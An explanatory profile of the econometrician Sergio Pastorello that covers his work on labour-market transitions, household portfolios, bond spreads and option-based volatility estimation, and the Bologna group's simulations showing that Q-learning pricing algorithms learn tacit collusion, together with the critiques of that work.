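# Sergio Pastorello, econometrician and co-author of research on algorithmic collusion

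## Who is Sergio Pastorello?

Sergio Pastorello is a professor of econometrics at the University of Bologna, in Italy, known among economists for two bodies of work. With the econometrician Éric Renault and others, Pastorello developed ways to estimate how much asset prices fluctuate, using the prices of options (contracts whose value depends on those fluctuations). Later, with the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and Vincenzo Denicolò, Pastorello ran experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating.

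An econometrician uses statistics to measure economic relationships, such as how much a rise in inequality changes the risk of a banking crisis, or how quickly unemployed people find work. Economic data rarely come from controlled experiments and often leave out what the economist wants to know, so much of the work consists of modeling how the data arose and estimating that model from the data. Pastorello has both applied existing methods and developed new ones.

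### Training and the thesis problem

Pastorello's *Curriculum Vitae* of 2021 lists a degree in statistics from Padova in 1987, a master's degree in mathematical economics and econometrics from Toulouse in 1990, and a doctorate in economics from Bologna in 1992. The doctoral thesis was called *Labor Market Transitions: an Econometric Analysis using Discrete Time Observations*.

The difficulty comes from the "discrete time observations". National labour surveys interview people at separate dates and record whether each person has a job, but not what happened between interviews. Someone who had work in January and again in April may have kept the same job throughout, or may have lost it in February and found another in March. Pastorello explained in *La mobilità nel mercato del lavoro* (1993), an article whose full title is close to an Italian version of the thesis title, that such data cannot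 be used with the models economists usually apply to individual moves, because those models require the length of each spell of work or unemployment.

Pastorello turned instead to continuous-time Markov processes. In the simplest model of this kind a person can move at any moment, and the chance of moving depends only on the person's present state. Suppose there are two states, and that employed people lose their jobs at a rate λ while unemployed people find jobs at a rate μ. Of the people who have work at one interview, the share without work at an interview t months later is

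λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t)).

If λ is 2 per cent a month, μ is 10 per cent a month and interviews are three months apart, about 5.0 per cent of those with jobs at the first interview will be out of work at the second, although some 5.8 per cent will have lost a job in between. The survey misses most of the people who make up the difference because they were back at work by the second interview. About 25.2 per cent of those unemployed at the first interview will be in work at the second. The economist can recover both rates from these two shares without observing any job loss as it happens. The shares add up to 1 − e^(−3(λ + μ)), which determines the sum of the two rates, and the ratio between the shares determines how that sum divides.

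This example illustrates four terms that recur throughout Pastorello's work. The rates λ and μ are parameters, fixed but unknown numbers in the model. The backwards calculation is an estimator, a rule that turns data into a guess at the parameters. Each person's situation on the days between interviews is a latent variable, which affects the data but which nobody observes. To test the estimator, an econometrician can run a Monte Carlo experiment. The econometrician chooses the true rates, has a computer generate thousands of artificial surveys from them, applies the estimator to each survey and measures how far the guesses are from the true rates. Mathematical theory often guarantees only that an estimator comes close to the truth when the sample is very large. A Monte Carlo experiment gives an idea of how it performs with a sample of realistic size.

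The simple model's weakness is that it treats everybody alike, although some people find work much faster than others and the slower ones pile up among the unemployed. In a 1993 article, Pastorello stressed the need to account for such differences and adapted an algorithm, published by Kalbfleisch and Lawless in 1985, so that it used all the survey's information on people's observable characteristics. Using the Italian quarterly labour force survey for January 1985 to April 1986, Pastorello then estimated a reduced form of the model, which describes the moves without explaining them, and a structural form, which derives the moves from a theory of how people choose between states as their circumstances change.

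In a companion paper, *Un modello di Markow per l'analisi del mercato del lavoro* (1992), Pastorello applied the Markov approach to the region of Lombardy, paying particular attention to the implicit restrictions of such models. In another, *Structural and Reduced Form Analysis of Labor Mobility Processes with Discrete Time Observations* (1992), Kamionka and Pastorello compared France with Italy. Economists still face the problem of estimating moment-to-moment transition rates from interval data. *A general methodology to measure labour market dynamics*, a later paper by others, does this with Italian data to evaluate a reform of temporary contracts.

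### Posts and teaching

Pastorello's employment in the two decades after the doctorate is poorly documented. The CV lists only the Bologna professorship, held since April 2011. Two earlier papers place Pastorello at Bologna's economics department, but neither gives a job title. They are Moretto and Pastorello's *Entry-Exit Timing and Profit Sharing* (1995), a theoretical study of how a firm's option to close and reopen a plant shifts bargaining power between shareholders and workers, and Miniaci and Pastorello's *Mean-variance econometric analysis of household portfolios* (2010). The working papers of 1992 came out in Bologna and Toulouse series, but this isn't evidence of a job, since departments also issue work by students and visitors. It remains unclear which positions Pastorello held between 1992 and 2011, and whether any were outside Bologna.

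The University of Bologna's staff page lists Sergio Pastorello as a full professor in the Department of Economics and director of the bachelor's degree in Economics and Finance. Pastorello's timetable for that degree included an econometrics course from September to December 2025 and a machine-learning module, part of a larger data science course, from March to May 2026. Pastorello's 2021 CV already names machine learning among the graduate courses taught, along with financial econometrics, asset pricing and quantitative marketing. Pastorello has also supervised master's theses in this area. The university lists one on machine-learning methods for estimating what would have happened without a given event or policy, and another on detecting emotion in Italian tweets about gender-based violence.

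### Households, banks and government bonds

Pastorello has also applied econometric methods to many questions besides options and algorithms, including the demand for money in the euro area and the savings of Italian families. His most developed work on households is a 2010 article with Raffaele Miniaci on what explains the mix of assets a household owns.

Miniaci and Pastorello started from mean-variance optimisation, the textbook theory in which an investor weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance. With one risky asset, the share of wealth the investor puts into it equals its expected return above the safe rate, divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of the return. If the return has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a household that expects the asset to beat the safe rate by 4 percentage points and has a risk aversion of 4 will invest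 a quarter of its wealth in it. A household that expects 8 points and has a risk aversion of 8 will invest the same share, so an economist who sees only the holdings cannot separate differences in expectations from differences in risk aversion.

Zero holdings add to the difficulty. Miniaci and Pastorello assumed that households cannot take short positions, that is, sell assets they do not own to bet on a fall in price. A household that narrowly decides against an asset then looks the same as one that would never buy it. With two risky assets there are four possible regimes: neither asset, only the first, only the second, or both. The article's central theoretical result is an explicit solution to the household's problem that links these regimes to three latent variables. Miniaci and Pastorello estimated two versions of the model on American households from the 2004 Survey of Consumer Finances.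 The probit version used only each household's regime, while the tobit version also used the amounts held. They simulated the tobit version to see how household characteristics affect the chance of each regime and the demand for each asset. They also compared the predicted latent variables with what households had said about expected returns and risk, which is a valuable check because a model can fit people's holdings well and still be wrong about their reasons.

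In a sequel, *Return expectations and risk aversion heterogeneity in household portfolios*, Bucciol, Miniaci and Pastorello (2017) used those self-reports in the estimation itself. They inferred each household's expectations and attitude to risk from its portfolio holdings and its stated willingness to bear financial risk, taking its property and business wealth as given.

The paper on banking crises has no latent variables and deals with a much more contested subject. After the 2008 crisis, the economist Raghuram Rajan argued that growing inequality in the United States had created political pressure for easy housing credit, which had distorted the financial system. Earlier tests of the idea had mixed results, and several looked at whether inequality was rising. In *Income inequality and banking crises*, Bellettini, Delbono and colleagues (2019) looked at how high it was, because theory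 and earlier evidence connect household debt with inequality over the long run, and a growth rate removes that long-run part.

They used yearly data on 33 advanced countries from 1970 to 2011 and a logit model, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The model gives the probability of a crisis as 1/(1 + e^(−x′β)), where x contains a country's characteristics, including its inequality one to three years earlier, and β contains the parameters. The main measure of inequality was the Gini index, which runs from 0, where everybody has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. In the fuller of their two specifications, which controls for bank credit, each additional Gini point multiplied the odds of a crisis a year later by about 1.2. In the 2017 preprint, the economists estimated that a rise of one standard deviation, which they gave as 5.87 points, increased the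 probability of a crisis by 3.81 percentage points. That is large compared with the average crisis frequency of 4.8 per cent, but a table in the same preprint gives a standard deviation of about 3 points for this sample, which would reduce the effect to roughly 2 percentage points.

There are other reasons for caution. Banking crises are rare, so the simpler specification includes only 24 in 588 country-years, and it correctly classified just two of them. The economists did not control for each country separately because that would have meant dropping at least a third of their observations. They controlled for six world regions instead, so lasting differences between countries in the same region could still explain the association. When they also controlled for decades, the Gini result disappeared in the simpler specification and was significant in the fuller one only at the 10 per cent level,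 which is looser than the customary 5 per cent. Their second measure, the share of income going to the top 1 per cent, held up better under these controls but lost its significance when they left out either Western Europe or North America and Australasia together. The evidence reasonably supports a link between high inequality and banking crises in rich countries, but it does not establish that one causes the other.

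Pastorello also used latent variables in his work on government bonds. During the euro area's debt crisis, traders and ministers watched the spread, the gap between the interest rates on Italian and German ten-year bonds, to judge how risky Italian debt had become. Coroneo and Pastorello (2020), in *European spreads at the interest rate lower bound*, asked whether the spread was still a reliable measure of that risk once interest rates had fallen very low. Rates cannot fall much below the return on holding cash, because investors would hold cash instead.

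Their model gives each country a shadow rate, the short-term interest rate that would prevail without the floor. The actual short-term rate equals the shadow rate or the floor, whichever is higher. If the floor is zero, the Italian shadow rate is 2 per cent and the German one is minus 1 per cent, then the shadow spread is 3 percentage points, but the market spread is only 2 because the floor stops the German rate from going below zero. Long-term rates depend on the short-term rates that investors expect, so the floor also distorts ten-year bond yields, though the effect is milder and more complicated.

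Coroneo and Pastorello fitted the model to German and Italian government bond yields and to euro area swap rates, which they used as a proxy for a risk-free rate, from January 2001 to January 2020. Five hidden factors drive all three sets of rates: two common factors, one specific to Germany and two specific to Italy. They estimated these factors with the extended Kalman filter, which revises its estimates each time new data arrive. They found that in 2012 the floor was holding the ten-year spread between Italy and Germany down by as much as 53 basis points, or 0.53 percentage points. They also calculated that lowering the floor by 20 basis points would widen the spread by up to 7 basis points, even if Italy's creditworthiness did not change.

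A shadow spread is estimated from a model, and another model would give somewhat different numbers. The most persuasive evidence in the paper therefore comes from the separate market for credit default swaps, which insure investors against a government's default. The relation between the price of that insurance and the observed spread broke down around the turn of 2012, just as expected German rates approached the floor, but the relation between that price and the shadow spread stayed stable over the whole sample. Pastorello has since applied the method outside the euro area, to American and British bonds. In the Bank of England working paper *Across the borders, above the bounds*, he, Coroneo and Kaminska found that the effects of American monetary policy on British interest rates after 2009 were non-linear and asymmetric.

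## How did Pastorello estimate volatility that nobody can observe?

The latent variable in Pastorello's early financial research was volatility, the typical size of the fluctuations in an asset's price. Traders can see a share's price, but they can only infer its volatility. From about 1993, Pastorello worked with Éric Renault, who was then in Toulouse, where Pastorello had taken a master's degree. They and their co-authors sought to infer volatility from option prices.

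### Options and implied volatility

A call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset, such as a share, at a fixed price (the strike price) on a future date. If the strike price is 100 euros and the share is worth 110 euros on that date, the option pays 10 euros. If the share is worth 90 or 50 euros, the option pays nothing. The owner gains from large rises but loses no more from a large fall than from a small one, so an option on a more volatile share is worth more.

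Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for that value in 1973. They assumed that the share's volatility, σ, never changes. The option's price then depends on σ and on things anyone can look up: the share price, the strike price, the interest rate and the time left, h, in years. The formula is simplest when the strike price, discounted to today at the interest rate, equals the current share price. Such an option is "at the money", and as a fraction of the share price it costs

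2Φ(σ√h/2) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a volatility of 20 per cent a year and three months to run, the option costs 4.0 per cent of the share price. A trader can also use the formula backwards. If the market price of the same option is 5.0 per cent of the share price, the volatility that reproduces it is about 25 per cent, and this is the option's implied volatility.

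If volatility were constant, all options on the same share would have the same implied volatility, and it would not change over time. *Stochastic Volatility*, a survey of the field by Ghysels, Harvey and Renault (1995), documented that this is not the case. Calm and turbulent periods alternate, and very large price moves are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Implied volatility also varies with the strike price, often in a U shape that traders call the smile. For options close to expiry, it can range from 15 to 25 per cent on the same asset at the same moment.

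Stochastic volatility models let σ vary at random. In the version that Pastorello used with Renault and Nizar Touzi, the logarithm of volatility follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which means that random shocks push it around while it drifts back towards a long-run level:

d log σ = k(a − log σ)dt + c dW.

Here a is the long-run level of log σ, k is the speed at which log σ returns to a, dW is the random shock in a short interval dt, and c scales the shocks. If k is 4 a year, half of any gap between log σ and a closes in about two months. The econometrician has to estimate a, k and c without any data on σ.

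John Hull and Alan White had shown in 1987 that when volatility is random but its shocks are independent of those to the share price, an option's price is the average of the Black-Scholes prices over all the paths that volatility might take before expiry. The implied volatility of a short-dated, at-the-money option is therefore close to the volatility that investors expect on average over the option's life, which can differ from today's. If volatility is 30 per cent today, its long-run level is 20 per cent and k is 4, then without further shocks it will average about 26 per cent over the next three months, and a three-month option will have roughly that implied volatility. An econometrician who wrongly believed that volatility never drifts back would take 26 per cent as today's figure.

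The problem is circular because the econometrician needs the parameters to work out today's volatility from an option price, and needs the volatilities to estimate the parameters. Pastorello worked on two methods for solving this problem, indirect inference and latent backfitting.

### Indirect inference

The standard approach, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. When volatility can't be observed, the econometrician has to average that probability over every path volatility could have taken, which was barely feasible in the early 1990s. It is much easier to simulate the model by choosing a, k and c and having a computer draw volatilities and prices. In *Indirect inference*, Gourieroux, Monfort and Renault proposed a method that requires only the ability to simulate the model.

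The econometrician starts with an auxiliary model, which is easy to estimate but may be wrong, and fits it to the real data. This gives a set of numbers, β̂, that summarises the data. The econometrician then picks trial parameters θ for the model of interest, simulates artificial data from it and fits the same auxiliary model to those data, which gives a second summary, β̃(θ). The last step is to adjust θ until the two summaries are as close as possible, by minimising

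(β̂ − β̃(θ))′ Ω (β̂ − β̃(θ)),

where the matrix Ω sets how much weight each part of the summary receives. If the two models have the same number of parameters, the summaries can usually match exactly and the weights make no difference.

A wrong auxiliary model can still lead to the right parameters because it distorts the real and the simulated data in the same way. Gourieroux, Renault and Touzi (1994) gave a simple example in *Calibration by Simulation for Small Sample Bias Correction*. The maximum likelihood estimate of a normal variable's variance is too low on average, by a tenth when there are ten observations. Simulations with a true variance of 1 would then give an average estimate of 0.9, so an econometrician who gets 0.9 from the real data will conclude that the variance is 1. They proved that this correction is exact on average if the bias is a linear function of the parameters.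 In other cases it removes the leading part of the bias, provided the number of simulations is very large.

The correction is useful here because volatility changes slowly. At short intervals, each value of log σ, measured from its long-run level, is a fraction of the previous value plus a shock, and the fraction is close to 1. Least squares tends to underestimate such fractions, which makes volatility seem to return to its long-run level faster than it does. Gourieroux and colleagues cited a case with a true fraction of 0.9 in which the estimate was too low 89 per cent of the time.

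### Are option prices more informative than asset prices?

In *Statistical Inference for Random-Variance Option Pricing* (2000), Pastorello, Renault and Touzi used indirect inference to find out how much option prices help in estimating a stochastic volatility model. They ran a Monte Carlo experiment on two estimators, one based on the asset's own price and the other on option prices. They kept both simple, with no more summary statistics than parameters, and simulated the model in continuous time to avoid errors from dividing time into steps.

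Ghysels and colleagues described the estimators in a 1993 version of the paper. The asset-price estimator used GARCH(1,1) as its auxiliary model, in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and the square of yesterday's unexpected return. The estimates were right on average in large samples but imprecise. The other estimator used implied volatilities, which are biased measures of actual volatility. Indirect inference can correct for this bias because the implied volatilities of the simulated options have it too.

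The option-based estimator was much more precise in samples of typical size, and it took no more computing. Ghysels and colleagues called it "far more efficient", without giving a figure. This makes sense because a single day's return contains very little information about volatility. A share with a volatility of 20 per cent a year has a daily standard deviation of about 1.3 per cent, so if returns are normal it moves by less than 0.4 per cent on about one day in four. With half the volatility it would do so on almost one day in two, so one quiet day is weak evidence of low volatility. The price of an at-the-money option, by contrast, is almost proportional to the volatility investors expect.

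The experiment relied on two strong assumptions. The first was that there is no volatility risk premium, meaning that investors ask for no extra return for the risk that volatility will change. The same a, k and c then describe both the actual movements of volatility and those built into option prices. The second was that there is no leverage effect, the tendency of volatility to rise when share prices fall. Ghysels and colleagues noted that this effect is appreciable for shares but small for exchange rates, so the model is better suited to currencies.

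Pastorello, Renault and Touzi also took their option-pricing model as given, which is a more basic limitation. Their experiment gives a good reason to use option prices, but the gain in practice depends on whether the market prices options as the model assumes. Studies of real markets had reached conflicting results. Among those that Ghysels and colleagues reviewed, Canina and Figlewski found implied volatilities virtually useless for forecasting the volatility of the S&P 100 share index, while Day and Lewis, using weekly data and a different sample, found them informative and unbiased.

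### Latent backfitting

Latent backfitting deals with the circularity directly, by going around the circle until the answers stop changing. Renault and Touzi had proposed a procedure of this kind for option prices in 1996. Pastorello, Patilea and Renault (2003), in *Iterative and Recursive Estimation in Structural Non-Adaptive Models*, developed it into a general method. They wrote the observed prices as

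Y = g(Y*, λ(θ)),

where Y* is the latent variable, θ contains the parameters that govern its behaviour, and λ(θ) contains the numbers that the pricing formula g needs, which themselves depend on θ. For options, Y is the option price, Y* is today's volatility and g is Hull and White's formula. In this setting g has to be one-to-one, so that for given parameters each price corresponds to a single value of Y*.

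The econometrician guesses θ, inverts the formula to get Y* on every date, and re-estimates θ as if those values were observed data. The new θ gives new values of Y*, and the process repeats. Each step is fairly easy. For example, given a series of volatilities, estimating a, k and c takes little more than regressing log σ on its previous value. Maximising the likelihood of the option prices directly is much harder, because θ also enters through the inverted formula and its derivatives.

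Suppose, for example, that Y = Y* + 0.5θ, where θ is the mean of Y*, and that the observed mean of Y is 3. If the first guess is θ = 0, then Y* equals Y, so the next estimate is 3. With θ = 3, Y* equals Y − 1.5, so the next estimate is 1.5. The following estimates are 2.25 and 1.875, and they approach 2, which is correct because 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Each round replaces θ with 3 − 0.5θ, which halves the distance from 2.

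Replacing 0.5 with 1.2 makes the correct answer 3/2.2, or about 1.36, but the estimates run 0, 3, −0.6, 3.72, −1.46, with each error 1.2 times as large as the one before. The data still determine θ, and simple algebra would find it here, but the iterations do not. Pastorello and colleagues therefore required the updating rule to be a contraction, which means that each round of updating shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most c times what it was, for some fixed number c below 1.

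They showed that the updating rule also determines how precise the final estimate is. With one parameter, let r be the slope of the rule at the true value. In large samples the standard error is 1/(1 − r) times what it would be if the econometrician could observe Y*. In the first example r is −0.5, so the standard error is two-thirds as large, because θ raises the price both directly and through Y*. If instead Y = Y* − 0.5θ, the two effects partly cancel, r is 0.5 and the standard error is twice what it would be with Y* observed. If Y = Y* − θ, the mean price is zero whatever θ is, so it can't be used to estimate θ.

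Researchers who studied interest rates often inverted bond prices to recover hidden factors and then treated those factors as observed. Pastorello and colleagues pointed out that this is wrong in theory, because the inversion depends on unknown parameters. Ignoring that dependence can make the results look more or less precise than they are.

They also described cases where latent backfitting fails. In one example, Y* has an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ, and the price is Y = Y* + θ. If θ is 1.25, the mean price is 0.8 + 1.25 = 2.05, but a θ of 0.8 would give the same mean. Starting from a guess of 1, the iterations settle on 0.8. The data could have ruled this out, since no price can be lower than θ and the lowest price in a large sample will be close to 1.25, but the updating rule uses only the mean. For the Hull and White model, Renault and Touzi's simulations suggested that the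 iterations have only one resting point, but did not prove it.

The method resembles the EM algorithm, which alternates between predicting missing data and re-estimating parameters. The usual EM theory does not apply to the option case, because the parameters determine which latent values are possible given the observed prices. Latent backfitting also works outside finance. In a model of a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a job, Y* may be the strength of a person's preference, and the economist sees only whether it is positive. The economist cannot recover Y* exactly, so each round uses its expected value given the decision. Near the true parameters, the contraction condition holds for many common error distributions, including the normal and the logistic.

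Dominitz and Sherman had published a theory of the yes-or-no case in 2001. They required the updating rule computed from the actual sample to be a contraction, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. Pastorello and colleagues required this only of the rule that an infinitely large sample would give, but they also required the rounds to continue until the change between the last two was negligible compared with the sampling error. Dominitz and Sherman's condition implies theirs. Pastorello and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier condition might be easier to check in examples, but argued that their own gave clearer guidance on how many rounds to run.

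In a Monte Carlo experiment on simple interest-rate models, the three economists found that their approach was faster and more accurate than traditional methods based on the Kalman filter. The article drew several published comments, including Sims (2003) and Durham and Geweke (2003), and Pastorello and his co-authors replied in a *Rejoinder* (2003).

In practice, there are usually more option prices than latent variables. Garcia, Ghysels and Renault (2004), in *The Econometrics of Option Pricing*, noted that ten or more options on the S&P 500 share index may be actively traded on a given day. If the model has only one latent volatility, each option will generally imply a different value for it. The econometrician then has to judge which prices to trust, and can either use a single option and discard the rest or assume that the model prices some options with error.

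### Estimating the price of volatility risk

As evidence accumulated, it became harder to defend the assumption that investors ask for no volatility risk premium. Garcia and colleagues reported that most recent studies had found such a premium. Pastorello dropped the assumption in a project with René Garcia, Marc-André Lewis and Renault. The final version appeared in 2011, and an earlier version, *Estimation of Objective and Risk-neutral Distributions based on Moments of Integrated Volatility* (2006), sets out the method.

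Their model describes the variance V, the square of volatility, by

dV = κ(m − V)dt + γ√V dW,

where m is its long-run level, κ is the speed of return and γ is the size of the shocks. Investors who dislike volatility risk price options as if the speed were κ − λ and the long-run level were κm/(κ − λ), where λ measures the risk premium. If κ is 4, long-run volatility is 20 per cent and λ is 1, they price options as if volatility returned more slowly, at a speed of 3, to a higher level of about 23 per cent. Option prices alone cannot separate this premium from a forecast that volatility really will be higher.

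The economists therefore needed a separate measure of actual volatility, which they calculated from five-minute returns. The sum of a day's squared five-minute returns is a good estimate of that day's total variance. If volatility is constant during the day and returns are normal, an estimate from 80 such returns has a standard error of about 16 per cent of the true variance, compared with 141 per cent for a single squared daily return.

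In the simplest version of their method, they first estimated the parameters of actual volatility by matching the averages of the daily variance, its square and its cube to the values the model predicts. They then took a trial value of λ, found the volatility that would reproduce each day's option prices, and estimated the same parameters again from that series. If λ is right, the two sets of estimates should agree, so they chose the λ that brought the two sets closest together. They borrowed this matching step from indirect inference. They also derived approximate formulas for option prices to avoid slow calculations.

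Garcia and colleagues reported that the method worked well in Monte Carlo experiments for models with and without a leverage effect. They then applied the version without the effect to Deutschmark-dollar exchange rate futures, a sensible choice because the effect is weak in currencies. The method relaxed both main restrictions of the paper with Touzi, but it still depended on a particular form for the risk premium.

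Pastorello returned to the problem with a larger set of options. In *Estimating and testing autoregressive gamma volatility models for option pricing* (2017), Raggi and Pastorello estimated a model with several components of volatility from ten years of daily S&P 500 returns, realised variances and options. They used maximum likelihood and handled the latent components by simulation. Pastorello had also extended the iterative approach with Yanqin Fan and Renault in *Maximization by parts in extremum estimation* (2015). Their method splits a difficult estimation problem into an easy part, solved again in each round, and a hard part, evaluated at the previous round's estimate.

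## How did Pastorello come to study pricing algorithms, and what did the experiments find?

Pastorello's work on pricing algorithms goes back to 2016, when his Bologna colleagues Emilio Calvano and Giacomo Calzolari visited the university's computer science department. According to *When Computers Collude*, a Planet Money newsletter from the American broadcaster NPR, they talked to experts on artificial intelligence and took away a stack of material to study. They then built a simulation with Vincenzo Denicolò and Pastorello. The four economists released a working paper in December 2018 and published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in the *American Economic Review* in October 2020.

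No known source explains who invited Pastorello or which part of the work Pastorello did. The authors' names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate who contributed what. Pastorello had long tested estimators on simulated data, and that experience would have been useful in a project that simulates thousands of markets, but this link is an inference.

The group wanted to know whether algorithms could learn tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating, because each expects its rivals to punish a price cut. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might both charge a high price for years because each expects a cut to bring a few days of extra customers and then a price war. Competition law in most countries targets explicit agreements and tolerates tacit collusion, partly because regulators consider it almost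 impossible to achieve. The behaviour of several learning algorithms in one market is too complex to work out on paper, and firms rarely disclose their software, so the group ran simulations.

### How the algorithms learn

In the main experiment, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If they competed only once, each would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. In every period, each firm simultaneously chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

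An algorithm sets each firm's price by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. The algorithms remember one period, so a situation is the pair of prices the firms charged last time. There are 225 such pairs and 15 possible prices, which makes a table of 3,375 estimates. After charging price a in situation s and earning profit π, the algorithm updates one entry:

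new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × best Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor δ sets how much a profit counts if it comes one period later. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best estimate in the next situation is 5.2. The profit plus the discounted next estimate is 0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24. The algorithm moves the old estimate 15 per cent of the way from 5 to 5.24, which gives 5.036.

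The algorithm sometimes picks a price at random, because if it always chose the price with the highest estimate, it might never discover a better one. The probability of a random pick after t periods is e^(−βt). In the setting the group studied most closely, which they called their representative experiment, α is 0.15 and β is 0.000004. At that value of β, the algorithm still picks at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, but 2 per cent of the time after a million.

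A single Q-learning algorithm in an unchanging environment will find the best strategy under certain conditions. Two algorithms learning at the same time are not guaranteed to, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. The group therefore had to check afterwards what the algorithms had learned. They ran 1,000 sessions for every setting and stopped a session once neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly all sessions. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

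### How high did prices go?

The group measured collusion by the profit gain,

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π̄ is the average profit per firm once the algorithms have settled, πᴺ is the competitive profit and πᴹ is the monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In this market πᴺ is about 0.223 and πᴹ about 0.337, so firms that earn 0.32 each have a profit gain of about 85 per cent.

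Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of α and β, and the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across all of them. In the representative experiment it was 85 per cent. The group calculated that the two algorithms were playing best responses to each other's strategies in about half of those sessions, and that the average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2 per cent. They then changed the market in several ways, one at a time.

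| Change to the representative experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| No change | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost falls from 1 to 0.25 | 71% |
| Large random shifts in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

The results for three and four firms probably understate what the algorithms can learn. With four firms the table has over 750,000 entries, but the group did not increase exploration to match its size. When they increased exploration for three firms, the profit gain rose to almost 75 per cent. The evidence for collusion was weakest with random entry and exit, where both algorithms played best responses in fewer than a tenth of sessions and price cuts were often profitable.

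In the working paper, the group suggested that algorithms may be better than people at tacit collusion. In laboratory markets where people cannot communicate, two sellers sometimes manage to raise prices slightly, but three or more usually do not. The group was more cautious in the 2020 article, citing newer experiments in which three or four people did about as well as the algorithms and acknowledging that they had no direct comparison.

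### The forced price cut

An algorithm may charge a high price only because it has failed to learn that undercutting would be more profitable, so high prices alone do not prove collusion. Firms would presumably soon drop such software. Computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak had reported collusion between Q-learning algorithms in 2008, but the effect was even larger when the algorithms had no memory and so could not punish rivals. Pastorello's group followed the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments.

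They first tested cases where such a scheme cannot work. Algorithms without memory made only modest extra profits, as did short-sighted ones. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was 16 per cent, and up to 12 per cent could arise just because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price.

The main test was to let the algorithms settle on prices, force one to cut its price for a single period and observe how both responded. The most common price on which both algorithms settled was 1.78, at which each firm earns about 0.32 a period. A firm that cuts to 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78 earns about 0.35. In the next period the rival cut its price to about 1.54 on average, and the algorithm that had been forced to cut also charged a low price. With both prices near 1.54, each firm earns about 0.25, so the first period of the price war alone costs the firm more than twice what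 it gained from the cut. Prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and typically reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent.

The group took this as proof of collusion because the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable. They also noted that after a small forced cut, both algorithms then charged even less. This makes sense as a punishment but is hard to explain if prices simply drift back to a stable level after a disturbance.

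In this experiment each firm sees exactly what its rival charged. Real firms may see only that their market has weakened, without knowing whether a rival cheated or demand fell. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested Q-learning in such a market, adapted from a 1984 model by Green and Porter. The algorithms still learned to collude, given enough time. Low prices set off price wars that were harshest at the start and then faded, whether the cause was cheating or a fall in demand. Timo Klein found something similar in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where firms take turns setting prices. When the algorithms had few prices to choose from, they reached collusive equilibria. With more prices, they increasingly settled into price cycles that were still above the competitive level.

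### Is the learning too slow to matter?

With settings at the middle of the group's range, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices change once an hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, a critique first released in 2022, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth only 0.6 per cent of the same profit today, which supports their argument. They also objected that competitors must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. In their view, that much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

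The group had anticipated part of this in the 2020 article, which called the timescale an open issue and left the use of different algorithms for later research. They pointed out that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete and that firms can train algorithms in simulations before using them. Their own experiments weaken the second point. When they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It recovered almost to the old level in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that could still be tens of thousands of periods in a real market.

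They also expected more advanced algorithms to learn faster. Q-learning updates one entry at a time, so learning about a price of 1.62 doesn't change its estimate for 1.66. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks and adjusts its estimates for neighbouring prices together. In the same market, some pairs of algorithms learned to sustain high prices with punishments within about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly.

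However, the collusion was much weaker. The average profit gain was about 30 per cent, less than the 40 per cent firms would get by choosing prices at random. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests, compared with 41 per cent early in training, when prices were still close to competitive. Profitable cuts usually gained very little. Frick's results show that fast collusion is possible in this market, but not that it is reliable.

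### Genuine or spurious collusion?

Another group of critics, John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, found that Q-learning algorithms could settle on high prices even when they had no memory or maximized only current profit. Punishment can't explain high prices in those conditions, so the algorithms must have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The Bologna results might have had the same cause.

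The group replied in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023) that the difference lay in how the algorithms explore. Asker and colleagues had used optimistic initialisation, which starts every estimate far too high. Each time the algorithm tries a price, it earns less than the estimate, lowers that estimate and moves on to another price. Exploration ends once the estimates are in line with actual payoffs. If a low price earned nothing because the rival happened to charge even less, its estimate may stay low, and the algorithm may never try that price again. Random exploration makes the algorithm more likely to return to it.

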